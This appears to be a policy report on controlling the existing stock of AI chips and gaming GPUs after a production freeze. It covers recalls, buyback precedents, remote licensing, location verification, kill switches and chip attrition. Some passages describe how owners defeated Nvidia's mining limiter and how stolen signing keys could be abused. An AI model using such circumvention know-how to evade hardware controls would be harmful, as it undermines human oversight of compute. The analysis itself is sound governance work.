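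An accelerator that earns its owner $5,000 a year after costs and should last three more years is worth $15,000, ignoring interest. If production stopped and the shortage doubled its yearly profit, it would be worth $30,000. With nothing better coming, the owner might also run it for five years, which would raise its value to $50,000. Demand could well grow enough to cause such a shortage. Emberson and Sevilla, as summarised by Bogaart and colleagues, estimate that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold, though they say the two are hard to compare.

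Expected price rises would push the price up further, because an owner who thinks chips will cost twice as much next year has no reason to sell at today's price. Each purchase also makes the remaining chips scarcer, and a buyer that wants the whole stock has to pay enough to persuade even the owners who value their chips most.

Gamers don't usually earn money from their cards, but they want to keep playing, so cash is little use to them if they can't buy another card. During the shortage of 2021, German retailers at one point charged about three times the list price for Nvidia's newest cards, according to the hardware site 3DCenter. At three times the launch price, buying every desktop card would cost $210 billion, or 27% of the cloud firms' 2026 spending. A monopolist might do better to offer a replacement, such as a console that runs only approved games.

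Compulsory purchase would keep prices down. Scher and colleagues expect the US government to rely on the Fifth Amendment, which allows it to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Courts usually base compensation on market value, excluding any increase caused by the government's own project. If the monopoly created a shortage, they might therefore not award owners the higher price that resulted, though the owners would sue for it.

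A buyback can also bring in hardware that poses no risk. If the monopolist offered $249 for any GTX 1060, people would turn in broken and forgotten cards. Scher and colleagues propose buying broken AI chips at a discount to stop anyone from repairing them, but few people would repair a ten-year-old gaming card to train AI.

### What a high return rate leaves behind

Even a return rate that would be very high for a normal recall would leave millions of cards in private hands. The table uses 190 million boards and the earlier average of 0.05 H100-equivalents per board.

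| Return rate | Boards left (millions) | H100-equivalents left | Cards of the RTX 4090's class left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 | 4.75 million | 2.85 million |
| 95% | 9.5 | 475,000 | 285,000 |
| 99% | 1.9 | 95,000 | 57,000 |

Even if 99% of the cards were collected, the rest would have almost as much rated computing power as the 120,000 H100-equivalents that Tesla reported owning in 2025, but they would be scattered across nearly two million owners.

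The table assumes that people return fast and slow cards at the same rate. They probably wouldn't, because the owner of an RTX 4090 has more to lose than the owner of a GTX 1060. If 95% of all cards came back but the missing 5% were the fastest ones, those 9.5 million boards would add up to about 2.35 million H100-equivalents, five times the figure in the table. If the missing cards were all GTX 1060s, they would add up to only about 86,000. The return rate for fast cards should therefore matter more to a monopolist than the overall rate.

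How much the remaining cards matter also depends on what the monopolist fears. In the earlier estimate, 100,000 RTX 4090s could repeat GPT-4's training in about five weeks. If owners returned 99% of every model of card, fewer than 100,000 4090s would be left in the world. If they returned 95%, someone would have to find and buy more than a third of the remaining 4090s, which would be hard to do quietly. A recall could therefore make it very difficult to build a large secret cluster of gaming cards. It would do much less to stop people from running finished models at home, since one card is enough for that.

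### What gun buybacks collected

Gun buybacks give some evidence of how many people will give up a legally bought possession when a government asks. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and bought about 640,000 guns over the following year. The purchases cost roughly A$300 million, funded by a temporary income-tax levy. Nobody knew how many banned guns existed, so the compliance rate is unknown. *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (Leigh and Neill, 2010) estimates that the programme removed about a fifth of all guns in the country.

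Owners had reason to comply because the government published a price for each model, keeping a banned gun became a crime after the amnesty, and the massacre had created strong public support. But people could still buy other types of gun, and by 2025 Australians owned more than four million guns, more than before the buyback. The stock of chips would not refill this way if a monopolist had stopped chip production.

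New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns after a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in March 2019. Police collected the guns at events in community halls and stadiums, and offered to pick them up from people's homes. *Part 3* of the Office of the Auditor-General's review reports that owners had handed in or modified 61,332 guns by 13 February 2020. The auditor could not judge compliance because nobody had a reliable count of the banned guns. The scheme may have reached most of them, since 61,332 was near the bottom of the range police had estimated for the total. But police had also said there could be as many as 240,000, according to American Rifleman's *New Zealand Gun Buyback Program Plagued By Failures* (2020), an article in a gun owners' magazine. In that case, the scheme reached only 26%.

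The total of 61,332 also includes guns that their owners kept. The NZ Herald reports that police-approved gunsmiths could modify some of them to meet the new rules. Modification might also work for graphics cards, if technicians could limit a card's use for AI without ruining it for games.

1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police, but cost blowout* (2020) gives an estimate of up to NZ$35 million for administering the buyback, against NZ$18 million planned. The ACT party, which opposed the scheme, reports in *$139m gun buyback a disaster from start to finish* that owners received NZ$104 million. Administration therefore added about a third to the bill, or roughly US$350 per gun. At that rate, collecting 190 million graphics cards would cost another $66 billion, nearly as much as the cards themselves. The actual cost should be lower, because people can send graphics cards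 by mail.

New Zealand's National Party, then in opposition, said police had acknowledged that most law-abiding gun owners complied with the buyback but gangs and criminals did not. The party wanted to discredit the scheme, but that pattern would not be surprising. A recall of graphics cards would likewise collect them first from people who never meant to train AI.

Canada's gun buyback shows what happens when owners doubt that a ban will last. The government has outlawed about 2,500 types of firearm since 2020 (Bronskill, *CP NewsAlert*, 2026). Individual owners had from 19 January to 31 March 2026 to declare their guns for compensation. In total, 37,869 owners declared more than 67,000 guns (Government of Canada, *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing*, 2026), about half of the 136,000 the government had planned to buy. A gun-owners' group objects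 that the government's target had moved from 136,000 to 151,000 and then 155,000 (Wilson, *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP*, 2026). The guns declared amount to 43% of the highest target.

Wilson's article, published four days before the deadline, gives a count of 51,000, so perhaps a quarter of the declarations came in the final days. Deadlines evidently prompt people to act, but Canada has weakened its most important one. In June 2026, it extended the amnesty for the fourth time, until 90 days after the Supreme Court rules on a challenge to the ban, which will probably be in 2027. Owners who expect the court to overturn the ban lose only the compensation by waiting.

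Declared guns are not always collected. PolySeSouvient's *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026) says the Canadian government has not disclosed how many guns it recovered from individuals. About 8,600 declared guns remain uncollected because of laws in Alberta and Saskatchewan. If two provinces can obstruct their own national government, a monopolist should expect at least as much obstruction from foreign governments.

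Businesses took part in larger numbers. The Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) reports more than 61,900 guns in the second phase for businesses alone, and more than 142,000 declared, collected or destroyed across the whole programme. Shops had a strong reason to accept payment because they could no longer sell the guns. A distributor with unsold graphics cards would be in the same position if a monopolist banned their sale.

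Graphics cards would be harder to recall than guns in some respects. Gun owners usually need a licence, so police know who they are. Most people also accept that a rifle can kill, but it would be much harder to persuade them that the card they use for games threatens the world. A partial recall would also be less useful, because half the world's graphics cards is still far more than any one group could use to build a cluster, whereas collecting half of all guns may save lives.

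### The Galaxy Note 7 recall

Samsung's recall of the Galaxy Note 7, a phone whose batteries could catch fire, did much better. Samsung sold 3.06 million of them to customers in the autumn of 2016, and in January 2017 it announced that 96% had been returned, leaving about 120,000 unreturned. At the same return rate, 7.6 million of the 190 million graphics cards would not be returned.

Nearly everything favoured the Note 7 recall. Owners feared for their safety, the phones were only weeks old, and Samsung offered a refund or a different phone, with extra credit for customers who stayed with Samsung. The US government also banned the Note 7 from aircraft, which made it inconvenient to own.

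Samsung also used software updates to make the phone steadily less useful. Early updates stopped the battery from charging beyond 60%. In December 2016, when about 93% of American customers had returned their phones, Samsung announced an update that would prevent charging altogether. Verizon, a large American phone network, at first refused to distribute it because some customers might have no other phone in an emergency. It sent the update out in January, when a few thousand of its customers were still using their Note 7s.

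A graphics card recall would lack most of these advantages. The cards don't endanger their owners, many manufacturers sold them over a decade, and many of the cards have been resold. Samsung could also reach nearly every phone over a mobile network. The next section covers whether a monopolist could do anything similar to chips already in use.

### Gases left in old equipment

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the closest precedent for stopping production and leaving the existing stock in place. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Researchers call the gas already inside equipment a "bank", and the treaty did not require anyone to collect it.

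Lickley and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone layer and climate*, estimated the size of these banks by combining production records with measurements of the gases in the air. They found that the banks of the two main CFCs were larger than recent international assessments had suggested and could explain much of the gas still escaping. If nobody collected the banked gas, it could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and add the equivalent of 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

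There is no worldwide return rate for CFCs because there was no worldwide recall. Some countries required technicians to capture the gas when they repaired or scrapped a machine. The United States banned deliberate venting in 1992, and as new CFCs became scarce, the recovered gas became valuable enough to resell. Technicians therefore had a legal and a commercial reason to collect the gas, but neither applied to much of the CFCs held in foam inside the walls of buildings and old refrigerators.

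CFCs are harmless until they leak, and each tonne can leak only once, so the remaining stock shrinks as it does damage. A graphics card can run a dangerous model every day until it breaks. But a monopolist wouldn't need to collect every chip to prevent a large training run, whereas every tonne of escaped gas adds to the damage.

The CFC banks also made it harder to catch cheating. Emissions of CFC-11 rose unexpectedly after 2012. Scientists first had to rule out leaks from old equipment, and nobody knew exactly how much gas that equipment held. Lickley and colleagues found that the banks could not account for the increase, and other scientists traced much of it to eastern China, where it probably came from illegal new production. A monopolist that found an undeclared cluster would have a similar problem, because the chips might have come from the old stock or from a secret factory. Unlike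 gas, chips have serial numbers and manufacturing dates, which would often help it tell the difference.

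## Could it be disabled or limited from a distance?

A recall needs trucks, storage and the owners' cooperation. A monopolist could avoid much of that if it could do to other people's chips what Samsung did to the Galaxy Note 7, which it made steadily less useful through software updates. A remote limit of this kind needs four things:

- a function in the device that can block or slow the unwanted work
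- a signed instruction, which carries a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and which the device checks before acting on it
- a route for delivering the instruction
- a reason why the owner can't simply stay offline

The Note 7 met all four conditions: software controlled its charging, it accepted updates signed by Samsung, the updates arrived over the internet, and a phone is of little use if it never connects. A gaming card usually doesn't meet the last condition, because it can run a downloaded model just as well offline.

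### Drivers, firmware, operating systems and licences

| Where the limit sits | Whose signature counts | How it reaches the device | If the owner stays offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | The chipmaker's, and often the operating-system maker's | A download, often automatic | The old driver keeps working |
| Firmware | The chipmaker's | An update program that the owner runs | The old firmware keeps working |
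| Operating system | Microsoft's, Apple's or another supplier's | Automatic updates | The old version keeps working |
| Expiring licence | The licensing authority's | Regular renewals | The chip slows or stops when the licence runs out |

A driver is the program through which the operating system uses a graphics card. Nvidia could write one that recognised AI calculations and slowed them down, and most gamers would install it to get fixes for new games. But someone who wanted the card for AI would keep the old driver. Nvidia is also phasing out driver updates for the oldest cards. The GTX 1060, which represented 76 million boards in the earlier estimate, got its last regular driver update in October 2025 and will receive only security fixes until 2028.

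Firmware, the software stored on a device, is harder to replace than a driver because Nvidia's cards check for the company's signature before they run the most important parts of it. But the firmware already on a card also has a valid signature, and the card doesn't fetch a new version by itself.

Sony's PlayStation 3 is an example of what happens when owners can decline an update. In April 2010, Sony released a firmware update that removed the option of installing Linux, which some owners had used to turn the console into a cheap research computer. Anyone who refused the update lost access to Sony's online network, which most players wanted to keep. The US Air Force, which was building a supercomputer out of about 1,700 of the consoles, didn't need the network and kept the old firmware. Its main difficulty was with repairs, because Sony returned consoles with the new firmware installed.

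A monopolist could reach more machines through operating systems, because Microsoft and Apple already update most of the world's PCs automatically. Phones and consoles are easier to control than PCs, since most of them run only software that the maker has approved. Apple's Activation Lock, introduced in 2013, makes a stolen iPhone nearly worthless by requiring it to contact Apple's servers after a thief erases it. With the makers' help, a monopolist could therefore block AI programs on many phones and consoles, but these devices would contribute least to a rival's AI project. Servers and PCs are harder to control, because most AI servers run Linux, which anyone can copy and modify, and a PC owner can install it in an afternoon.

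An expiring licence removes the advantage of staying offline, because the chip stops working unless somebody renews the licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this "offline licensing" and describes chips that work only while they hold a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a RAND design in which a chip whose licence had run out would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has already sold server processors with some features locked until the customer pays.

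The most detailed design for limiting an AI chip remotely is by James Petrie, who also co-wrote the census and retrofit proposal discussed earlier. It spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling an essential piece of logic. Every circuit holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works and that only a signed licence can refill. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops its piece of logic and the chip produces errors. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Engineers have to include the circuits before the factory makes the chip, so no update can add them to chips already sold.

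### What current chips have

Data-centre chips have several of the necessary parts because cloud companies wanted to protect customers from one another. According to Ansari, every H100 contains secret keys that Nvidia fuses into it during manufacture. The chip checks its firmware for a valid signature when it starts, and it can send an outside party a signed report of its identity and the software it is running, a process called attestation. It also has a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read, and counters that record how many operations it has performed.

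Gaming cards have signed firmware, but Nvidia doesn't offer its trusted execution environment or remote attestation on them. An authority that sent out an update to limit the cards would therefore have no reliable way to confirm that a particular card was running it.

Even the H100 falls well short of what a monopolist would need. Its counters are meant to help programmers find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for enforcement because people can reach them through the firmware. The protected area did not yet work across large clusters when the surveyed studies were published. More importantly, these features do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack, so they would do little to stop an owner with physical access from changing how the chip behaves.

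Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Chip registries and software that checks a chip's location are "near-term", which means they need engineering but no basic research. Hardware off-switches "require R&D", which means they are plausible but nobody has shown a working prototype. Remote disablement gets the same technical rating but is politically speculative, because few countries would accept chips that a foreign government could turn off.

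How secure a mechanism has to be depends on who wants to defeat it. A company trying to avoid a licence fee will mostly look for mistakes in the software. A well-equipped government can open a chip and alter its circuits, but Ansari points out that doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be prohibitively expensive. Once one person finds a way to defeat the software, however, everyone else can use the same method. Software attacks are therefore the greater worry for gaming cards, which have tens of millions of owners.

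### Checking a chip's location

A location check is the most mature kind of remote control, though it only reports where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Since nothing travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. If a server there gets a signed reply within one millisecond, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away, because light covers 300 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go both ways. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, could not reply in less than 25 milliseconds. Its owner can add delay to make it seem farther away but can't make it seem closer, as long as the key stays inside the chip. Brass and Aarne, whose work Ansari cites, estimate that several dozen servers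 would be enough for a worldwide system, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

Network delays make the location estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The method also doesn't identify the chip's user, who could be renting it from another continent.

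Nvidia introduced a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025, and foreign cloud companies will have to use it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, or about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had made by late 2025. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, and that the tool supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. This excludes the H100's generation, which is about 4 million chips.

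Regular checks would have helped in the Malaysian case described earlier, because the replies would have slowed down or stopped once the chips left for China. But somebody would still have had to recover the chips from a country that didn't want to return them.

### Why a retrofit usually needs someone on site

O'Gara and colleagues note that retrofitting a mechanism may require only new firmware or drivers if the mechanism can use security features the chip already has. A cooperative cloud company could install such an update on a hundred thousand chips without opening any servers.

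Proving this to an authority that doesn't trust the company is harder. The authority needs to know that the update is on every chip, that nobody will put the old firmware back, and that the owner hasn't altered the hardware to bypass the limit. If a chip supports attestation, the authority can check some of this remotely through a signed report. For an older chip or a gaming card, an inspector would have to examine the hardware in person.

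A stronger retrofit adds hardware, such as a separate security processor that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the system, inside an enclosure that erases the processor's keys if someone breaks in. Technicians have to open the server, fit the device, test it and seal the case. Their visit also confirms whether the chip is at its registered location.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, gives the most widely used estimates of how long it would take to develop such a mechanism. They thought that less secure versions might be ready within months. They estimated two to five years for a version good enough to deter capable governments that might cheat in secret but would face serious consequences if caught. Ansari cites a somewhat different range from the same work, 18 months to four years of development, followed by another four years before enough chips with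 the mechanism were in use.

MIRI still considers two to five years the best estimate, because it knows of no significant progress since 2024. It thinks technicians could then retrofit old chips in one to two years if the authorities were already tracking them, so the two steps would take three to seven years in total. MIRI therefore considers gathering the chips at monitored sites the only feasible option for now, short of destroying the chips.

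Rough arithmetic supports the one-to-two-year figure for data centres. If 20 million accelerators sit eight to a server, there are 2.5 million servers. A thousand teams that each retrofitted ten servers a day would finish in 250 days. A thousand teams that each visited 20 homes a day would need 26 years to reach 190 million gaming cards, assuming every owner let the team in.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

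Nvidia has already tried to stop owners of gaming cards from using them for one kind of calculation, mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In early 2021, miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers couldn't get them. On 18 February, Nvidia announced that its next card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The card went on sale a week later, and in May Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards.

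The design was stronger than a simple driver setting, since Nvidia said the driver, chip and firmware checked one another. Miners still defeated it, and by May 2022 they could run the limited cards at full speed. Ethereum abandoned mining that September, which removed most of the reason for the limit.

Nvidia applied the limit only to new models and newly made cards, and said it would not slow down cards that people had already bought. A monopolist would be trying to restrict cards already in use, which Nvidia did not attempt even though it controlled the drivers, held the signing keys and had a commercial motive.

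Mining was also much easier to limit than AI would be. Everyone who mined Ethereum had to perform the same calculation, because the network would reject any other result. AI has no such fixed calculation, and programmers can rewrite a model's software in many ways. Games also use the same circuits as AI models, for example to sharpen images, so a limit that slowed those circuits would make games run worse. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but that nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. If a detector wrongly slowed just 1% of 190 million boards, 1.9 million owners would have a reason to complain or to look for a way around the limit.

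The limit worked for a while, and slowing rivals for about a year might suit a monopolist that only wanted to stay ahead. It would be much less useful against someone prepared to store the cards and wait.

### Replacing the Secure Boot certificates

Secure Boot is the closest thing PCs have to a worldwide permission system. When a PC starts, its firmware checks the first programs it loads against a list of trusted certificates, which identify whose signatures to accept. Nearly all Windows PCs sold since 2012 came with certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. Two of these expired in June 2026 and a third in October.

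Microsoft had to put new certificates, issued in 2023, into the firmware of PCs worldwide. It began offering them in February 2024, more than two years before the first deadline, and sent them out gradually through Windows Update. Each PC's manufacturer had to sign one of the new certificates, so Microsoft depended on dozens of other companies. Some PCs needed new firmware from their makers before they could accept the certificates. PCs with Windows 10, which Microsoft stopped supporting in October 2025, could get the certificates through Windows Update only if their owners had signed up for extended support.

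In this case the preparation took years, even though the function, the signatures and the delivery route all existed and hardly anyone had a reason to resist. A monopolist that wanted to use the same route to limit AI would need the cooperation of Microsoft and the PC makers, and many owners wouldn't want the update.

Expiry did not disable PCs either. Microsoft told owners that a PC without the new certificates would still start and receive ordinary Windows updates, but would miss new protections for the start-up process. PC firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature, partly because a PC's clock can be wrong. Microsoft could have revoked the old signatures instead, so that PCs would not start older software, but revocation easily affects machines it was not meant to. In August 2024, an update meant to block some insecure Linux start-up programs left people who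 had both Windows and Linux on their PCs unable to start Linux.

Most PCs also let their owners turn Secure Boot off. Gamers have a good reason to leave it on, because some recent games, including Battlefield 6, won't run without it, but that doesn't matter to someone who has bought a stack of used graphics cards to run AI models. Because Secure Boot governs how the PC starts, it has no direct control over what a graphics card calculates afterwards.

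### The dispute over kill switches

The argument about remote shutdown began with concerns about chip smuggling. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* describes lawmakers' plans to go further and disable chips remotely if an adversary used them illegally.

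On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, the chip made for Chinese buyers, and referred to the American calls for tracking. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials also warned the company against tracking features and "potential backdoors". China did not publish evidence that the H20 had any.

Nvidia answered within a week that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that a kill switch would give hackers a way in. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in this position, because Chinese customers would be unlikely to choose a chip that Washington could turn off. The company again stressed that there was no kill switch when it introduced its location software that December, according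 to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025).

Nvidia has softened its position on tracking more than on shutdown. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

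The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that the final text could appear within days. Beijing had denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

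The Chip Security Act would do little about chips that people already own. It excludes consumer hardware and does not require chips to have an off switch. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March, which applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so a chip that stays with its present owner in a foreign data centre would fall outside it. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and could use only techniques that were feasible on the day the bill became law. It could also choose periodic inspections instead of an electronic method. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrived.

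### What an attacker could do with a universal off switch

A breach at Nvidia itself gives some support to the company's warning about hackers. In February 2022, hackers stole a large amount of its internal data, including two certificates it had used to sign software. Criminals soon used them to make malware look like genuine Nvidia programs. The certificates had already expired, but Windows would still accept some drivers signed with them.

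Signing keys for chip firmware are valuable to an attacker even without an off switch. A switch would make a stolen key more dangerous, because the attacker would have a tested command for stopping the chips and a network for delivering it, instead of having to work out how to do damage. If the monopolist had used one key for everything, there would be no way to confine the damage to one country or company.

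Two incidents give an idea of what could happen if chips were disabled remotely. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into the management network of Viasat, a satellite internet company, and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems across Europe. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. Owners of disabled AI chips could not get replacements this way if factories had stopped making them. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but airlines and hospitals were still recovering days later because staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

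A chip with an expiring licence doesn't need a stop command, but an attacker can do harm by preventing renewals. A longer licence gives more time to restore the service, but it also lets stolen chips run for longer. Suppose a licence lasts 30 days and chips renew it every week. If the licensing service failed, every chip would have at least 23 days left, which should be enough time to repair it. But a stolen cluster of 1,000 H100s would also keep running for at least 23 days, and it needs only 12 to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft treaty bans a training run. With a seven-day licence renewed daily, the stolen cluster would stop before reaching that limit, but hospitals and banks would also start losing their chips if an outage lasted more than six days.

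Better design could reduce the danger. Chips could slow down instead of stopping, and separate keys for each batch or region would limit the damage from a stolen key. For the largest data centres, a switch with these safeguards might be worth the risk, because there are few sites to protect and one site is enough to train a dangerous model. The case is much weaker for gaming cards. A universal switch would expose well over a hundred million PCs to a single failure, and the people who most worried a monopolist would be among the first to disconnect.

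The most effective safeguard would be to divide control of the switch. Petrie and colleagues have proposed that certain operations should need approval from all or most of a group of governments. The same rule could apply to a shutdown, so that no single thief or official could order one. A group of countries enforcing a treaty might accept this, but a monopolist would find it hard to accept, because if its rivals held some of the keys, it might need their consent to turn off their chips.

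## Does the problem shrink or grow with time?

A monopolist that had closed the chip factories could leave the remaining hardware alone and wait for it to wear out. This would work only if chips disappeared faster than people learned to get the same results with less compute.

### How often chips fail

One of the best public records of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs that ran in Tennessee from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation and found that failures depended heavily on cooling. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong et al., 2023) looked at the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Over nearly seven years, 4,220 of them had one of the two main kinds of failure, a memory error or a lost connection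 to the rest of the computer.

The failure rate was about 4% a year (4,220 failures over 100,000 GPU-years). Both kinds of failure were typical signs of a bad resistor on the circuit board, so a better design might have failed less often. But the operators also installed more than 10,000 newer GPUs, far more than the recorded failures, so they probably replaced many of the old ones as a precaution.

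The software engineer Sean Goedecke, citing Titan's survival curves, reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of each cabinet survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from over 90% in the coolest positions to just over 60% in the warmest, which works out to yearly losses of between 2% and 8%.

Epoch AI used the same machine to reach a much higher figure. *GATE* (2025), its economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of computing hardware fails each year, because Titan's GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. That average seems to leave out the GPUs that never failed. At 30% a year, only 12% would have survived for six years, but 78% of the older GPUs never recorded a failure, though some of them spent less time in the machine.

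Newer chips run hotter and under heavier loads. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Tom's Hardware extrapolates this to a failure rate of about 9% a year. But an interruption doesn't always mean a dead chip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studies two and a half years of errors on Delta, a system at the University of Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. The most fault-prone GPU component was a small control processor, and restarting the server cleared its errors. On average, servers were available 99.5% of the time.

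Old chips can also keep working after their first owners are done with them. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, a data-centre GPU two generations older than the H100, and ran it for a year. They recorded 58 faults and fixed 50 of them with a reset. The other eight required new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. That is a GPU loss of 0.8%, but one failure is too few to give a reliable rate, and the team had stress-tested the GPUs beforehand and rejected the weak ones.

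There is less evidence about gaming cards. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* says that a well-kept card lasts up to eight years, which is a rule of thumb, not a measured failure rate. If cards last eight years on average, owners lose about one in eight each year. The Jon Peddie Research forecast implied a life of four and a half years, which would mean annual losses of 22%, but that figure includes working cards that people replaced.

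### Working chips that owners retire

The better evidence suggests that AI chips last longer than the three years many people believe. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs still in full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the French supercomputer Jean Zay uses its GPUs intensively for five or six years and then moves them to lighter work for several more. Goedecke traced the three-year claim to an anonymous Google engineer, whom an anonymous investor quoted on social media, probably from a paid interview.

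A chip can lose its commercial value long before it breaks. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, reports an investor's argument that competition from newer chips makes AI hardware worthless in as little as three years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the computing power per watt of AI supercomputers rises by 34% a year. Goedecke gives the example of the B100, which reportedly uses twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. A data centre with a fixed power supply can therefore do two and a half times as much work by replacing its A100s with B100s.

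If nobody sold B100s, most A100 owners would keep their chips, because the alternative would be an empty rack. A chip can also remain useful after losing nearly all its market value. Cao and colleagues report that the price of a V100 fell from $10,000 in 2018 to about $60 in March 2026. When they ran a 70-billion-parameter model, electricity cost about thirty times as much on V100s as on H100s, but still only 7 to 28 cents per million tokens, depending on the country. A commercial provider was charging 88 cents for the same amount of output from a similar model.

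Attrition would slow after a production freeze, because owners would stop retiring chips that still worked. Companies already find uses for old hardware. SiliconANGLE describes cloud firms that move older GPUs to less demanding jobs. Fortune (2025) reports on networks that link unused chips in homes, offices and old cryptocurrency-mining servers, though the analysts it quotes could not tell how many chips take part.

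The stock would also be young when the freeze began. The computing capacity of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 70% of that capacity is always less than a year old. At the more recent rate of 2.6-fold, the share is about 60%. If chips become much less reliable when old, most of the stock would not reach that point for several years.

A monopolist could speed up attrition by refusing to repair chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that 2–5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month, and that many failures needed repairs by the manufacturer. Without repairs, IBM would have lost 22–46% of its hardware in a year. Owners could respond by taking parts from broken machines. Cao and colleagues built their whole cluster from used parts, and keep 10% more GPUs than they need. Seven of the eight parts they had to replace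 were ordinary processors and network cards, which a monopolist that controlled only AI chips could not withhold.

### Doing the same work with less compute

Training methods and data improve, so training a model of a given ability takes less compute each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a level of ability that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach this year will take 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²⁴ the year after. The letter g stands for this yearly factor in the calculations below.

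The most widely used estimate of g is about 3, from a study by Ho and colleagues (2024) of language models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put it between 3 and 4, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed 4.

Several newer estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach that level and measures how fast this record fell. The record fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. The paper forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes similar comparisons and gets a median of 10, but individual results range from 2 to 400,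 and it calls the method "quite unreliable".

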